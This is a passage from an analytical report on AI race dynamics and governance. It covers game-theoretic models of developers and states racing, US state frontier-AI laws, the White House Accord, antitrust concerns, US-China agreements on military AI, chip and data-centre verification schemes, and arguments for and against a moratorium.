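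A government could instead give money or cheap computing power to the more careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses another race model to show that this can backfire. Subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. One possible reason is that the subsidy helps the more careful developer catch up with a less careful leader, which then cuts more corners to stay ahead.

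In the same model, if "safety-conscious" means that a developer expects to lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more safety-conscious one won't give up as much safety to compete. Cheaper computing power for everyone can help or harm, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. These results are a reason to prefer safety research that every developer can use over subsidies for a favoured company.

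### Three state laws

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. The payments news site The Paypers described California's and New York's laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covered Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
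| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A company at the threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, and one with annual revenue of $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. If a month's lead over a rival is worth even 1% of annual revenue, it is worth at least five times the fine. The fine may get a company to file reports on time, but it is too small to affect how fast the company develops models.

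Disclosure can still change incentives through the people who read it. In the two-company game, a company gained less from being the only one to cut safety when customers avoided the less safe company, but customers can do this only if they know which company is less safe. A published framework helps, but a company could publish an undemanding one, and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

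Whistleblower protection changes a different incentive by making it less risky for employees to report a danger. Uber's engineers had well-paid jobs to lose if their project failed, and an employee in that position takes a large personal risk by speaking up. Reducing that risk makes it more likely that managers who cut corners will face consequences.

Illinois's audits should do the most to reduce what developers gain by cutting safety, because an outsider will check developers' claims about themselves. This makes violations more likely to be detected, which raises the expected penalty, as a larger fine would. The effect will depend on the standard that auditors apply. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a company could pass more easily by promising less in that framework.

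### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company committed to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
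- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says that turning its steps into law may make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

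The Accord had no deadlines until December. The companies then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

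Gan applied the model of three racing companies to the Accord and concluded that the Accord would not slow the race. Each company could still choose its speed and would gain as much as before by arriving early. Racing companies would therefore still put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because they do not limit speed. A voluntary pledge to slow down would not help either, because each company would do better by breaking it.

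The audits could still make development safer at a given speed. In Gan's example, a fivefold rise in safety spending lowered the probability of catastrophe to 54% despite faster racing, which indicates how much the audits might achieve. But the Accord does not commit the companies to spending that much.

Gan's model gives no commercial advantage to a company that customers consider safer, so it leaves out one way audits might slow companies down. If auditors published their findings and customers acted on them, a company could lose business by rushing. But the Accord does not require the companies to publish the findings. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client.

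### Fewer developers or an agreement between them

Competition policy usually tries to keep several companies in a market so that customers get better products and lower prices. In a dangerous race, more competitors can also reduce safety, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan calculated this effect for different numbers of companies, each with its own computing power.

| Racing companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
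|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that an extra company adds danger only by making the others go faster. If each company instead brings its own danger, adding companies doesn't always make them race harder, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

A government could use such results to justify approving a merger between AI developers, but the merger would reduce one structural risk by increasing another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted monopolies among the structural harms of AI, and experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated the centralisation of power as one of the most severe risks.

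In Gan's model, a common rule would lower the risk of catastrophe more than reducing the number of companies from three to two. If three companies followed the best rule that delayed the end of the race by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, which is lower than with two racing companies. With no limit on the delay, it would be 6%.

The companies might break antitrust law if they agreed on such a rule among themselves. Rivals that agree to release better products more slowly may look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Gan notes that the Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may already raise antitrust concerns.

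American law allows some cooperation between companies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies might use a meeting about safety to discuss prices. If a legislature imposed these standards instead, companies would have less need to negotiate with each other.

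### Do rules hold back innovation?

Companies and politicians often argue that rules slow innovation, drive developers abroad and help foreign rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it relies on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow companies down significantly, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even with few safeguards.

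Against the second assumption, Abiri points to Britain's financial regulator, which lets companies test new products under supervision. This cut the average time to authorise a product by 40%, and participants raised about 15% more money. Some of the difference may be because stronger companies apply. The scheme also makes it easier to get permission, so it is poor evidence that strict safety tests would burden companies little.

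The US Food and Drug Administration is a better example, and it also bears on whether regulators are competent enough. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees, and its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before the law to about 9.9 months in recent years. Abiri credits clear procedures, fixed timetables and adequate resources. An AI regulator with enough money and staff might likewise be stricter and faster, though it would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

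The fear that companies will leave has some support. OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to countries with little oversight, and 43% of founders in a British survey said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But many who consider moving will stay, and their reasons for considering it may have little to do with regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's technology gap much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than to its digital laws. A government can also apply its rules to every company that sells in its market, which reduces the benefit of moving.

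Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. New York's revenue threshold avoids part of this problem by exempting small developers.

Safety rules can cost an industry little even when each company has a reason to cut safety on its own, so the reply that such rules cost little does not undermine the structural argument. A developer that delays its product by a month to run a test may lose customers to its rivals, but if the same test delays every developer by a month, none of them loses ground to the others and customers only wait a little longer.

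This stops being true if a close rival is outside the law's reach. Suppose a third company works abroad in the race where the leader is 0.3 ahead of its nearest domestic competitor. The domestic companies must keep their safety at 0.6 or above, and if the leader can't win, it does no more than that minimum.

| How far the foreign company is behind the leader | Risk of disaster without the law | Risk with the law |
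|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 70% | About 80% |

In the first two rows, the leader can obey the law and still win. In the last row, the foreign company wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, so the law makes a disaster more likely.

As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites a popular ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri concludes that a country gains little by giving up safety for such a short advantage. But in the race model, having a close foreign rival also makes a purely domestic rule risky.

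The danger is smaller if the rival's government also has rules. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. American companies that describe their Chinese competitors as unregulated therefore exaggerate the disadvantage they would face. But either country could relax its rules to catch up, so each government's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

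## Agreements between rival states

Two governments that fear each other's progress in AI could agree on common limits, but no authority above them can enforce the agreement, whereas a national regulator can ban a risky product for every company at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the difficulty with Bob Work's remark that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Policymakers like Work know that such weapons can cause accidents. Without an enforceable agreement, even a government that takes this danger seriously may accept it to avoid losing a war.

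Work's position leaves room for restraint. If two rivals both follow it, neither adopts the weapons, because each is waiting for the other. But each has to judge whether the other has adopted them. Suppose each government has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that its rival has. The chance that neither makes this mistake in five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If better information cuts each government's yearly chance of a mistake to 1%, the chance that neither makes one in five years rises to about 90%.

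### The four conditions for a working norm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed four things that a working norm requires. The table applies them to limits on developing AI and to limits on using it in nuclear forces.

| Condition | Developing AI | AI in nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of the problem | Weak. Governments fear losing the race as well as losing control. | Fairly strong. No government wants a launch that it did not intend. |
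| Agreed lines | Possible for computing power, harder for capabilities | Clear for the launch decision, unclear for warning and advice |
| Means of monitoring | Partial, through chips and data centres | Very poor, because the software runs inside secret systems |
| Credible punishment | Trade restrictions or a resumed race | Few options that would not add to the danger |

Inconsistent terminology complicates agreements. The US administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers usually reserve the term for future systems that greatly exceed human abilities. A treaty on superintelligence could therefore cover all AI, including spam filters, or no existing system. China also takes a broader view of the danger. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI as a risk to its regime and ruling party as well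 as to international security.

On nuclear forces, governments agree most easily that a human should decide whether to launch. But a president with four minutes to choose from three options is still making that decision, even if software wrote the options and left out a better one. Kimball points out that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the United States develop criteria for how and when to keep humans involved in all nuclear-related processes.

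A threat to punish a violation is most credible when carrying it out also benefits the state that made it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that answers a violation by dropping its own restraint gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so its threat is credible. But if a state believes that a race would probably end in disaster, it would hurt itself by joining one, and its rival may guess that it is bluffing. A threat to respond in kind is also less credible with nuclear forces. If one state let software launch its missiles, a rival that copied it would double the number of systems that could fail.

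### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited two treaties as evidence that rivals can hold off a technology's destabilising effects, at least for a while. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in May 1972. It barred each side from building a defence of its whole territory and limited each to two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they agreed to cut this to one site each.

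Limiting missile defences can help prevent nuclear war because defences are much more useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and a first strike would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, but if the attacker's defences could stop 95 of those, only five would arrive. The same defences might be hopeless against all 1,000. By giving up national defences, each side protected the other's second-strike capability, and neither had to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's interceptors.

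The treaty met the four conditions fairly well. Both governments understood the problem, and they could count interceptors. They monitored each other with satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The large radars that a national defence needs take years to build and are hard to hide. In 1983 American intelligence found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. If either side had abandoned the treaty, the other could have built defences and more missiles of its own.

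The treaty ended because the United States withdrew in June 2002, not because of cheating. President George W. Bush had given the required six months' notice in December 2001. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. North Korea and Iran were the usual examples. The treaty had set the payoffs between two states, and the threat from others changed those payoffs for the United States. Bush could also expect a mild reaction from Russia, because its arsenal was too large for a small American defence to stop. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to American missile defence.

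Like missile defence, AI could make a first strike more attractive, even if a government wants it for other reasons. A few states also lead in both technologies, which makes negotiation simpler. But interceptors and radars are large and have little civilian use, while a program for tracking submarines can run on ordinary computers. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) often compared AI with nuclear weapons but concluded that the two differ fundamentally and that AI needs new frameworks.

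The number of rivals has also grown. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers. If the United States, Russia and China each kept 1,000 warheads, each would face 2,000 if the other two acted together, and no set of limits could let all three match the combined forces of the others. New START has no successor, and a 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

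### The Montreal Protocol

The second treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Each country paid to replace its own CFCs while every country shared the benefit, so a government might have preferred to let others act. The treaty and its later amendments changed the payoffs in several ways:

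- **Trade measures:** Members restricted trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that stayed outside.
- **Funding:** Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped to pay their costs.
- **Substitutes:** Chemical companies developed replacements, and a common ban gave these products a market. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

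Trade measures work better as more countries join. Suppose there are 100 countries, complying costs each of them 2, and every member costs an outsider 0.05 in lost trade. With 20 members, staying outside costs 1, which is cheaper than complying. With 40 members, the two costs are equal. With 60, staying outside costs 3, so outsiders do better by joining. To make sure the protocol started with a large group, its drafters allowed it to take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

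Governments could copy parts of this for AI. They could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept safety rules, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that agree not to develop the most dangerous systems. But a trade restriction encourages a country to comply only if complying lets the country avoid it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China as part of their competition, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US tightened the rules again in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. If it succeeds, threatening to withhold American chips will no longer put pressure on China.

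The case for acting on CFCs was also easier to make. American officials had calculated that controls would benefit the United States even if no other country acted. A country that kept making CFCs after everyone else had stopped would have gained a small and shrinking market, whereas the last state to keep developing advanced AI might gain a decisive military lead. Narrower AI systems could provide some of the medical and economic benefits of more powerful ones, but a state that wants a military lead has no obvious substitute for the more powerful systems.

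CFCs can also be detected by sampling the air, unlike a secret AI project. Even with a worldwide network of instruments, scientists took until 2018 to report that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have no treaty limiting AI. Their agreements so far are closer to confidence-building measures, which Lonergan describes as voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They aim to prevent a war that starts by accident or misunderstanding. They include no verification or enforcement, and they leave each side free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

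In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had launched a broader political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China and Russia did not join in its first two years. The declaration can still spread common standards among allies, but Work was talking about adversaries.

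Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The 1972 agreement set rules of behaviour and brought the two navies together every year to discuss incidents, but it did not limit the size of either fleet. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems their militaries deploy. If an uncrewed Chinese boat rammed an American ship because the boat's software had misread a turn, the forum would give American officials a better chance of learning that it was an error before they retaliated.

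President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The American account also included plans for a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

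Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But this is the American account, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead in AI because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments evidently consider the agreement compatible with the AI race.

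Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses. Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on one such use, AI in nuclear forces, than about many other kinds of arms control. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Many AI standards and tests are also public because private companies developed them, so governments can more easily refer to them without revealing military secrets.

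Kimball wants the nuclear powers to go further by formally committing to human control, reporting regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and allowing independent audits. They could also discuss automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Finally, they could give up plans for immediate retaliation, which would leave them with less reason to automate the decision to launch.

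### Checking chips and data centres

Limits on AI development would need much stronger monitoring than a communication channel. The most powerful models require large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could start there. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe chips that carry a second, secure processor. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. The idea is still a proposal, and it would need several layers of protection:

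1. An international body would oversee the factories that make the secure processors, and a separate organisation would test them.
2. A registry would list chip factories, powerful chips and the data centres that hold them.
3. Officials would track chips from the factory to the data centre and check for tampering.
4. National intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and data centres, as they already do for nuclear weapons programmes.

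Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a secure processor for every device, and the device would shut down if the two processors gave different answers. A state could then trust the device even if it distrusted one of the processors. The second processor would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% of the price of a chip to 10%.

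Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examine one in every thousand, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised chip is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of compromised chips.

| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This protects well against a state that wants to train a huge model in secret, since the state would need many compromised chips. It does little against smaller violations. According to Aarne and Petrie, a few compromised chips may be enough to modify or run a model against the rules, and one may be enough to steal a finished model from the protected system. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise any compromised chip they examine.

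Data centres give inspectors something larger to look for. If a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellite images could show the construction work and the power lines, and inspectors could compare a site's electricity use with its registered chips. But a site with a thousand chips could go unnoticed, because it would need only 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use.

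The threshold between a large project and a small one also changes over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous capability to a third every year. A project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Aarne and Petrie accept that any threshold will be imperfect and want governments to renegotiate it over time. But inspectors who count chips cannot see the new algorithms that would require a lower threshold. States would also have to account for powerful chips made before the system began.

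Chip monitoring would help least with nuclear forces. A program that classifies radar signals may need only a few processors, and no state is likely to let a rival examine its command network. Even if inspectors confirmed that a system required human approval, its owner could change the software after they left.

### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

A state that breaks an agreement in secret gains until its rival finds out. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how long that can take before the agreement fails. Suppose two states get 3 a year while both keep it. A state that breaks it secretly gets 5 a year until its rival discovers this, after which both race and get 1 a year. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, and *k* the number of years before discovery. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

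3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ

This is the same as *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2. If *d* is 0.9, the agreement can survive a delay of up to six and a half years. If *d* is 0.7, the limit is just under two years, and if *d* is 0.5, it is one year. A state gives less weight to the future if the contest may soon be over, so the faster AI advances, the sooner inspectors have to find a violation. A method that exposes cheating after five years could support an agreement about missiles but not one about AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, restraint was also harder to sustain when private progress took time to become visible.

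Honest states suffer as well, because they cannot easily prove that they have no secret project. Opening more sites to inspectors would help, but it could also show a rival where the data centres are, how they work and which discoveries to copy. A government may refuse an inspection to hide a violation or to protect a legitimate secret. If its rival cannot tell which, the rival has a reason to prepare as though there were a violation.

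### Would self-interest lead states to a moratorium?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Critics replied that rivals would defect. Even if every state would be better off under a moratorium, each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan the month before to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

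Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that defection is not always in a state's interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, but the argument rests on an explicit model that readers can check. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe harms each state by C.

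W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In earlier models of this kind, such as the one by Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe was no worse than a rival's total victory. In this model, C can be much larger than anything a state could win.

Let *s* be the safety of racing (0.85), *q* the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about whether a lead will decide the race. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − *s*)/σ. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds:

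- The state pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- The state pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ *s*W(e^B − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table gives the thresholds for two equally capable states, for which *q* is one half.

| Beliefs | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
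| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the critics are right if C is below 1.6, because each state would race whatever the other did. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Between those values, it is stable for both states to race or for both to pause, and the result depends on how much each trusts the other to pause. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. If C is 3, it needs to be 48% confident, and if C is 6, only 13%. A government that is moderately worried about a catastrophe therefore needs good verification before it pauses, while one that is extremely worried needs much less.

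Unequal states may make different choices. If one leads by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It would pause if C were above about 1.4, even if its rival raced. The weaker state would still race until C passed 3.6, because cutting safety is its best chance of catching up. If C is 3 for both, the leader pauses while the weaker state races.

The model is biased towards a moratorium because, if both states pause, one of them still wins, with no danger and no loss from the delay. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits of AI and might last for decades, or end before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. Each state in the model makes a single choice, so the model does not show whether a moratorium would last if a later government thought the danger was smaller. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough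 to produce an agreement and that a lack of verification could still prevent one.

They think governments are moving towards the beliefs that would support a moratorium. As evidence that people see a larger C, they cite a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, and President Biden's executive order on AI from the same year. But the poll doesn't measure how governments estimate C, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

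Leaders' statements about the prize, however, suggest a W close to 1. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the commanding heights of science and technology. If either leader came to think that second place would be tolerable, the threshold for pausing would fall, even if he thought AI was just as dangerous as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage.
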